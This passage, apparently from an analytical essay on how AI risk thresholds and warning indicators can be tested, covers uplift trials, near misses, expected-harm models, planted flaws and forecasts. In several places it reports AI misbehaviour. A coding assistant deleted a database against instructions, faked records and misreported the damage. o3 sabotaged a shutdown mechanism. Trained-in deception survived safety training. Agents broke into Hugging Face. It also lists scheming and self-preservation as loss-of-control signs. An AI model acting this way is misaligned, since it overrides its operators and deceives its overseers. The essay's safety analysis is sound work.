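Some people would respond to this uncertainty by keeping precautionary thresholds, which require a developer to act when it can't rule out a dangerous capability. One argument for these thresholds is that waiting for a record of past cases means waiting for a catastrophe. The usual statistical estimate of the probability of an event that has never happened is zero, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), citing earlier work on reliability, calls inadequate for risk-averse decisions. Unlike a catastrophe, a needless safeguard can be reversed later. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it scaled up its safeguard testing to what a model at that level would require.

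The main objection to a "cannot rule out" standard is that no finite number of tests can bring the upper bound on a model's success rate to zero, so the standard is usable only if the developer says how much doubt is too much. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 attempts without a success, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Developers could answer this objection by stating that limit. It is harder to answer the objection that a threshold loses its value once almost every new model raises the same doubt, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests.

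A second proposal is to replace general thresholds with a safety case for each model, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used similar arguments. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers make explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. One advantage for AI is that a safety case concerns a single model, so it doesn't assume that successive models are the same. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the system.

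A safety case can't remove doubt about its own argument. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) wrote that one can rarely be certain a safety claim is true, and they expected expert judgement to still play a part. Suppose a developer argues that the risk is one in 10,000 and is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument is wrong, the risk could be anything up to 100%. The worst case overall is then just over 5%, nearly all of it from the chance of a mistake in the reasoning. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, developers did not usually supply a rigorous demonstration that software for the most critical roles was dependable enough. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a positive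 case similar to a safety case, and in biology that case stopped being convincing.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act as if they knew how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They hold that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify an estimate of asteroid risk with physics and thousands of small impacts. Because human extinction from AI has no similar cases and no reliable theory behind it, they call estimates of its probability "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and expert forecasters spent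 months trying to persuade one another, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were still 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

A good track record on other questions doesn't show whose estimates of rare risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% but is otherwise perfect. This forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Detecting the flaw with a standard scoring method would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

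A reader's comment below the essay suggests that when nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but they leave the argument for this to a later essay. Their objection concerns probabilities of extinction, whereas most developers' thresholds concern capabilities that testers can measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting those. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is zero. The disagreement is over more burdensome measures, such as a long pause or a ban on releasing open models.

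In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests giving policymakers more than a single probability. Suppose a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls belief, but a star is possible on four sides in six, which is plausibility. Someone who gives only a probability might say one in three, based on the sides they have seen, and hide how much they don't know.

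Two experts who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% could mean different things. One might have firm evidence on both sides, with a belief and a plausibility of 25%. The other might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn's method shows this difference but doesn't settle what to do. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 2%, the second expert's belief is too low to justify it but the plausibility is high enough, so a policymaker still has to decide which of the two to use.

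## What evidence can stand in for past catastrophes?

A catastrophe is the last step in a chain of events, and researchers can test some of the earlier steps. For a high test score to lead to catastrophe, the score has to reflect a real ability, someone has to be able to use that ability, the barriers in the way have to fail, and the damage has to be severe. Uplift trials, near misses, expected-harm models, planted cases and recorded forecasts each cover part of this chain.

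### Uplift trials

An uplift trial, such as the experiment that Karnofsky described, checks a proxy against what people can do with and without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, run by the nonprofit Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that does not cause disease, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

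The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

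Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

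Anyone relying on benchmark scores from the same period would have expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the trial. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial.

The trial was too small to show that the benchmark gave a false alarm. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

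Uplift also depends on the kind of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the trial with a study in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study had just 10 participants without a scientific background and 47 with one (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), but an effect this large is hard to reconcile with the laboratory result unless some of the benefit is lost in going from computer tasks to laboratory work.

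The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another when they reexamined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

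Choosing the pieces requires no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse. The trial gives this claim some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners.

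Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with stronger models. Anthropic has run smaller trials of its own, which score written protocols rather than laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance.

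The main practical problem with such trials is that they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate for one of the leading biology benchmarks. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. Those benchmarks need checking. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of their tasks no longer provide any information about what newer models can do.

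Even a large, up-to-date trial would test only some of what is needed to cause harm. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so its trial did not test whether a novice could obtain these, or whether anyone able to obtain them would want to cause harm.

### Near misses

Nuclear engineers have had few reactor accidents to learn from, so they also study events that could have become accidents. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme to estimate how close such events came to damaging a reactor's core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, regulations require power plants to report certain events, and NRC staff screen every report. If an event might be serious, they use a model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage.

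If something went wrong, such as a loss of outside power, the staff calculate the chance that core damage would follow, given any equipment that had also failed. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a nuclear plant has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing when needed, and a last backup that fails 2% of the time. If the plant loses outside power with everything in working order, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 20,000. If one generator is already broken, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000.

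Now suppose the generator is broken for six months but the plant never loses power. If the power had failed, the fault would have added 0.00095 to the chance of core damage. With a 1% chance of a power failure in those six months, the fault raised the overall probability of core damage by 0.0000095, or slightly less than 1 in 100,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. If the increase is at least 1 in 1,000, the event is a "significant precursor", which the agency reports to Congress. In 2024, for example, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant. The NRC estimated that this fault, which lasted 195 days, added between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. An analyst who counted only accidents would have missed it.

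The probabilities are only as accurate as the plant model. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 assumes that the generators fail independently, which would be wrong if both had the same defective gasket. The model can also leave out a sequence of failures that nobody has thought of. But engineers can test generators many times to learn how often they fail, and they can compare their calculations with a few real accidents, such as Three Mile Island in 1979.

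An AI version could start with events like one described in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the deletion could not be undone. The harm was limited, but analysts could ask what it would have taken for the same behaviour to cause a disaster.

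To answer that question in the NRC's way, AI regulators would need several things they don't have. One is a duty to report incidents, with a clear definition of what counts, because otherwise the record contains only the incidents that companies choose to disclose or outsiders discover. Analysts would also need to know how many AI agents did similar work without trouble. And they would need the equivalent of a plant model, which would list the barriers between an agent's first unauthorised action and severe harm, with a measured failure rate for each.

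The failure rates would be the hardest part to estimate. Suppose monitoring misses 20% of agents' escapes from the test environment, the target's defences fail 10% of the time, and the emergency response fails 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, all three barriers fail in 0.1% of escapes. But an agent skilled enough to avoid the monitor may also be skilled enough to beat the other defences. If the barriers tend to fail together, all three could fail in as many as 5% of escapes, 50 times the first estimate. The rates would also be harder to keep current than a generator's, which changes little from year to year, because developers replace their models every few months.

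Near misses test whether some barriers hold in real conditions, which no laboratory trial can do, but they don't test the barriers that did not fail. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the incident gave useful evidence about containment but almost none about what would have stopped a more capable agent from doing far more damage.

### Expected-harm models

An expected-harm model tries to cover the whole chain with a calculation. For each type of attack, it multiplies three quantities:

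expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model increases the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If the developer's access restrictions remove 90% of the exposure, the model adds $12.5 million.

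*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how such a calculation could help set a capability threshold. Society first decides how much risk it will accept, as US aviation regulators do when they allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Analysts then work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit. In the example, if society would accept at most $80 million a year in harm from the model, the success rate can rise to 2.4%, because 1,500 × 0.024 × $5 million is $180 million. The capability threshold is the test result at which analysts expect attackers to reach 2.4%.

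Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds would give a reason for putting a threshold at one level and not another, which most developers' policies lack. But Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend using the estimates to inform capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They also warn that a company that has to stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

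Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compared this with the $1 billion figure in a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. By their calculation, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep added harm below $1 billion a year.

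Most of the inputs are the authors' own judgements, as they acknowledge.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Harm from cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year | An outside estimate, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| The model's ability to carry out a long attack | Tests on AISI's simulated company network |
| How the $500 billion divides among types of attack | The authors' priors, adjusted to add up to the total |
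| How much AI increases the number of attacks and their success | The authors' priors |
| How much each form of restricted access reduces exposure | The authors' priors, with no source |
| How much AI helps defenders | Set to zero |

Anterola and colleagues defend the claim that public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion mark, but not their exact figure. They show that the claim holds even when some inputs change a lot. About $49.7 billion of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI probably helps defenders too. Removing all of it still leaves about $18.3 billion, and also using the lowest estimate of cybercrime would leave about $3.7 billion.

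But the comparison makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion. Any model that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed the threshold, and a widely used email program might too. The Californian figure also refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for a year of mostly small crimes, a mismatch that Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

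The proposed capability threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model did so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, up from 3 in the earlier evaluation. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and restricted access to some of its abilities. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but a shared one would have applied to Mythos Preview as well.

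The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering it. But with the type of interval used, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement adds no protection. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the rule in about 40% of ten-attempt tests.

Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any numerical estimate. Cybercrime data include figures on how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that all three quantities are guesses, and there are no data to correct a wrong guess.

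The structure of the calculation is uncertain too, because experts disagree about which steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has to complete every step, the probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, so help with one step has a limited effect. Raising the probability of a planning step from 50% to 100% can only double the total, for example from one in a million to two in a million. But if a step can be completed in several ways, blocking one of them achieves less. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works.

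Tests of AI models mostly cover the planning and knowledge steps, where scores are already close to the maximum. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that was still hard enough to be informative, accepted by several organisations and relevant to the whole chain of steps. They describe what a threshold would look like if experts supplied the missing estimates for the physical steps, but don't offer one for use today.

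An expected-harm model includes every step leading to harm, but it doesn't test any of them. It is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter most, so that researchers know what to measure next.

### Planted cases

AI researchers can create some of what they want to detect, whereas economists cannot create recessions to test their indicators. One team trains a hidden ability or flaw into some models and leaves others unaltered. A second team then tries to identify the altered models without being told which they are. Because the first team knows the answers, the researchers can fill in every cell of the warning table.

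Suppose the testers receive 20 models with a planted flaw and 20 without, and flag 18 of the first group and 2 of the second. Their hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. Their false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from 1% to 32%. With ten times as many models and the same rates, the interval for the hit rate would narrow to between 85% and 94%. A larger test only helps if the flaws differ, since 200 near copies of one flaw would show little more than whether the testers can find that flaw.

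In the exercise, where half of the models contain a flaw, 90% of the testers' warnings are right. That share would be far lower in real use if such flaws were rare.

Experiments have shown that some routine safety work can miss deliberately planted flaws. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research in which a team trained deceptive behaviour into language models and then applied standard safety training. The behaviour survived, and in some cases the training taught the models to hide it better. A developer who didn't know about the flaw could have mistaken this for an improvement.

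In another experiment, an AI agent learned to play a video game where the goal was to collect a coin. It did well in training, but when researchers moved the coin to the middle of the level, the agent ignored it and went to the far right. It had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, and the training levels could not reveal the difference because the coin was always at the far right. A test made of levels like those used in training would have had a hit rate of zero for this flaw.

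The detection rate for planted flaws depends on the testers, the time they have, and whether they can inspect the model's weights and training data or only send it questions. False alarms can also be miscounted, because a model without a planted flaw may still have a natural one, and a tester who finds it will be marked wrong.

The exercise doesn't test whether methods that find planted flaws also find natural ones. People design a planted flaw and train it into the model over a short period, while a natural flaw could develop gradually and take a form nobody has imagined. If natural flaws are harder to find, the hit rate measured on planted flaws is too high for natural ones. The exercise also doesn't test whether anyone would use a dangerous ability to cause harm.

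### Recorded forecasts and lists of warning signs

A forecast recorded in advance can't benefit from hindsight. If it is about an intermediate step, such as a test result, people can score it within months.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI were to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

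The experts also thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

A second group recorded forecasts of the Active Site trial's results before seeing them. It consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the results.

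| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists' forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Whole group's forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Forecasters erred in opposite directions in the two studies. In the first, they predicted that a model would match virologists on a written test years later than one did. In the second, they expected too much from such models in a laboratory. Raising the second set of forecasts to correct for the underestimate in the first would have made them less accurate. The virologists knew the most about the work and had the largest errors, though with only 17 of them this could be chance.

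The forecasts of the epidemic are much harder to check. If the annual risk stayed constant, the evidence would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1 only after almost 250 years without an epidemic.

The conditional forecasts can at least be checked against one another. Forecasters in the first study expected the risk to rise to about 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. The second group gave its forecasts after o3 had matched them, yet its median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The groups differed, and some forecasters may have doubted that the written test meant much. Even so, the gap is a reason not to use the first study to convert a test score into a probability of disaster.

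After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found mistakes corrected in newer models, which is a reason to expect higher completion rates than these, and repeating the trial would test the predictions.

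Lists of warning signs are a looser kind of forecast. Intelligence agencies developed them during the Cold War to watch for preparations for an attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the idea to loss of control, in which an AI system leaves its permitted limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the effects. They chose seven indicators, drawing on discussions with AI companies and researchers.

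| Indicator | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what is allowed |
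| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that fitted the training but not the designers' intention |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less reliable or less safe in use |

The list shows people where to look and separates expected signs from observed ones. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments or in use, with no loss of control so far on the scale they fear, so seeing one provides little warning by itself. How often each sign appears and how severe it is matter more, but the list sets no numerical threshold for either.

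Some of the examples also lack a comparison. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, so this figure means little without the rate for human-written code. In another example, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 experiments, but clearer instructions made such sabotage less common, so the count partly reflects how the researchers worded the task.

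The report combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5, but these are hard to apply to the 2025 incident of the deleted database. The incident was isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. But the report links it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and Level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of concealment and measurable harm. Level 4 also mentions widespread incidents, and it is unclear whether all of these conditions have to hold. The incident could therefore be at either level, and the report takes no position on the current warning level.

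### Which substitutes can reveal errors?

The table ranks the five substitutes from most to least informative about missed cases and false alarms.

| Substitute | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted cases | The share of planted flaws that testers fail to find | The share of clean models that testers flag |
| 2. Uplift trials | Whether people gain an ability that the proxy did not reveal | Whether a high score comes without a gain in what people can do |
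| 3. Near misses | Dangerous events that no threshold warned of | Very little, because a warning followed by nothing produces no report |
| 4. Recorded forecasts | Developments that came sooner than people predicted | Developments that people predicted and that did not come |
| 5. Expected-harm models | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

Planted cases rank first because only they give both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, and researchers can create as many as they are willing to make. An uplift trial is closer to real harm, but each trial is slow and provides only one comparison. A trial as imprecise as Active Site's can't show whether a high score was a false alarm.

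Whether forecasts or near misses should rank next is debatable. Forecasts can show both kinds of error and are much easier to collect, but they only cover questions that someone thought to ask, whereas a near miss can reveal a danger that nobody was looking for. A list of warning signs would rank below both until it includes dates and numbers.

Good results on one link can still leave the hit rate for catastrophes low. Suppose planted cases showed that testers find 90% of dangerous abilities, and that 70% of catastrophes would involve a model and an ability that they test. The tests would then warn of only 63% of catastrophes, and some of those warnings might not lead to the right response. Researchers can measure the 90%, but the 70% is a guess about events that have not happened. The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used open models and resold access, so even a perfect score on a developer's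 own planted cases would have been little help in predicting their attacks.

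## Does an indicator stay reliable once people and models react to it?

Planted cases, uplift trials and other substitutes for past cases show how well an indicator works at the time of the test. Once payments or a product launch depend on the reading, people change their behaviour, and AI models may too. A good response to a warning can prevent the event it predicted, people can optimise for the measurement itself, those who would lose out from an alarm can avoid raising one, and a model can recognise that it is being tested.

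### When the response prevents the event

After the Sahm rule signaled a recession in July 2024, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a point in September and by another half-point before the end of the year. No recession came. If the cuts prevented one, the rule's signal should count as a hit instead of a false alarm. The cuts probably didn't prevent one, because rate cuts take many months to affect hiring, and GDP was already growing well before the first cut. But the scorecard alone isn't enough to rule it out.

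The bias can be large. Suppose analysts follow an indicator for 200 periods. If nobody responded to its warnings, the event would happen in 20 periods, and the indicator would warn of 16 of them. It would also give 18 false alarms in the other 180 periods. The table compares that record with what analysts would see if people acted on every warning.

| | Nobody responds | Response prevents three-quarters of the events warned of | Response prevents all of them |
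|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Apparent false alarms | 18 | 30 | 34 |
| Apparent hit rate | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Share of warnings followed by the event | 47% | 12% | 0% |

The indicator is equally good in all three columns, but it appears less reliable as the response improves. An official who saw only the last column would stop using it, and the response would no longer prevent the 16 events.

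To correct the bias, analysts need to compare warnings that people acted on with warnings they ignored. If officials ignored a random half of the 34 warnings, the event would follow about 8 of those 17. If they acted on the other 17 and their response worked three-quarters of the time, the event would follow about 2 of them. The indicator's real accuracy is 8 in 17, and the difference between 8 and 2 is the effect of the response.

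Officials wouldn't ignore half of all pandemic warnings just to learn what their responses change, but a sharp threshold for action can provide a similar comparison. An economy with a Sahm reading of 0.49 is hardly different from one with a reading of 0.50, yet under Sahm's proposal only the second would receive payments. If the two then fared differently, the payments would be the likely reason. Economists would need many readings this close to the threshold, and the American record has few.

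AI safeguards prevent harm but leave the capability in place, so they bias only the score on harm. To correct that score, a developer could count the dangerous requests its filters blocked, then have experts test in a closed environment how far a model without safeguards would have gone in fulfilling them. OpenAI ran the reverse test when it checked whether its customer safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. Such tests can't show what a determined attacker would have tried after being blocked.

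### When the measurement becomes a target or a tool

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data is a poor guide to a new policy, because people formed their expectations under the old one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to Sahm's proposal. The half-point threshold fits decades in which a rise in unemployment did not trigger payments. If a law promised payments at half a point, worried households might keep spending because they expected the money. Some rises in unemployment would then stop at about half a point, and the threshold would give more false alarms than it did in the past.

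Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made the related point in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control something. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a simpler form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the early 1980s, the British government set targets for money supply growth because fast growth had tended to come before inflation. The money supply overshot the targets, but inflation fell. Banks, newly free of some controls, were competing for deposits that the measure counted but that people were not about to spend.

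The yield curve became a policy tool after 2008, when the Federal Reserve started buying long-term bonds to lower long-term interest rates. These purchases can shrink the premium that investors get for tying up their money in a ten-year bond. Suppose the three-month rate is 5% and investors expect short-term rates to average 4.7% over the ten years. With a premium of half a point, the ten-year yield is 5.2%, so the curve is not inverted. If bond buying removes the premium, the yield falls to 4.7% and the curve inverts, even though investors' expectations haven't changed.

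Bond buying has therefore probably made a slight inversion a weaker sign of recession, but it doesn't fully explain the false alarm that began in 2022. At times in 2023 the three-month rate was more than 1.5 points above the ten-year yield, so the curve would still have been inverted if the term premium had been a point higher. People have also used this explanation to play down a correct warning. In March 2006 Ben Bernanke suggested that a low premium made the flat yield curve less worrying, and a recession began less than two years later. An economist could add an estimate of the premium to the model, at some risk of overfitting.

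AI benchmarks can lose their meaning more directly, through contamination. Test questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may remember answers instead of working them out. If *c* is the share of questions whose answers the model has memorised and *a* is the share of new questions it can solve, then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model that can solve 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to half of the test will score 80%. On a test of hacking ability, memorisation makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can cause a false alarm. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it makes the model look safer, so a dangerous model can be missed.

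OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws before rating Astra Critical because it was concerned about contamination. The rebuild also helped because Astra had a perfect score on the old version, which therefore couldn't show how much better the next model was. But the new test will age too, because descriptions of the newer flaws can enter the training data of later models.

Safeguards can become targets too. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the security standard in Anthropic's old policy pushed staff to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of that policy, thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have made it more secure in general.

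### When an alarm is expensive for whoever gives it

From 2007 to 2015, Argentina's government published inflation figures that most outside economists considered far too low. It owed money on bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, so reporting lower inflation reduced those payments.

The NBER's committee has no such reason to distort its answer. Its members lose nothing by declaring a recession, and the data they use are public. They also face little pressure because no payments depend on their announcements. If Congress tied a stimulus programme to the committee's decision, politicians would take much more interest in who sat on it.

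AI developers set their own thresholds, run many of the tests and pay for the response. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Under its old policy, the company would then have had to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky did not think it could do this in time without a pause that might last years. He also expected such a pause to achieve little, because the evidence of danger was so ambiguous that most people would have seen it as a false alarm.

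In the cost-loss rule's terms, *C* was enormous and *e* was small. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed several times since.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress |
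| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the lower level, but found this increasingly hard to establish |
| February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 replaced both levels with one, at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic specified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not in how productive researchers are |
| July 8, 2026 | Version 3.4 took effect. Under it, a doubling of the rate of progress can count if Anthropic observes it or expects it |
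| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic declared the threshold met |

The timing in February looks bad, because Anthropic removed the lower level from its policy two weeks after reporting that this level was becoming hard to rule out. According to GovAI, the new threshold matches Anthropic's previous definition of the higher level. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to make an "affirmative case" at the lower level, which would have explained how it had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. It now only recommends something similar for the whole industry.

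The April change probably also raised the threshold, at least for anyone who had read it as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling productivity would not by itself double progress.

Anthropic had made a similar change before. According to its own log, it amended a footnote on May 14, 2025, so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but the change still made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic had to comply with it.

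There is a good case that the 2026 rewrite reflected honest learning. Karnofsky had been arguing for it for about a year, so it was not a sudden reaction to Opus 4.6. He had always regarded the original policy as a first version, and thinks people should judge each revision on its merits instead of treating any loosening as a betrayal. If companies get into trouble whenever they admit a rule was badly designed, they will keep bad rules and follow only the letter of them. He also expects Risk Reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because a frank conclusion no longer obliges the company to stop work.

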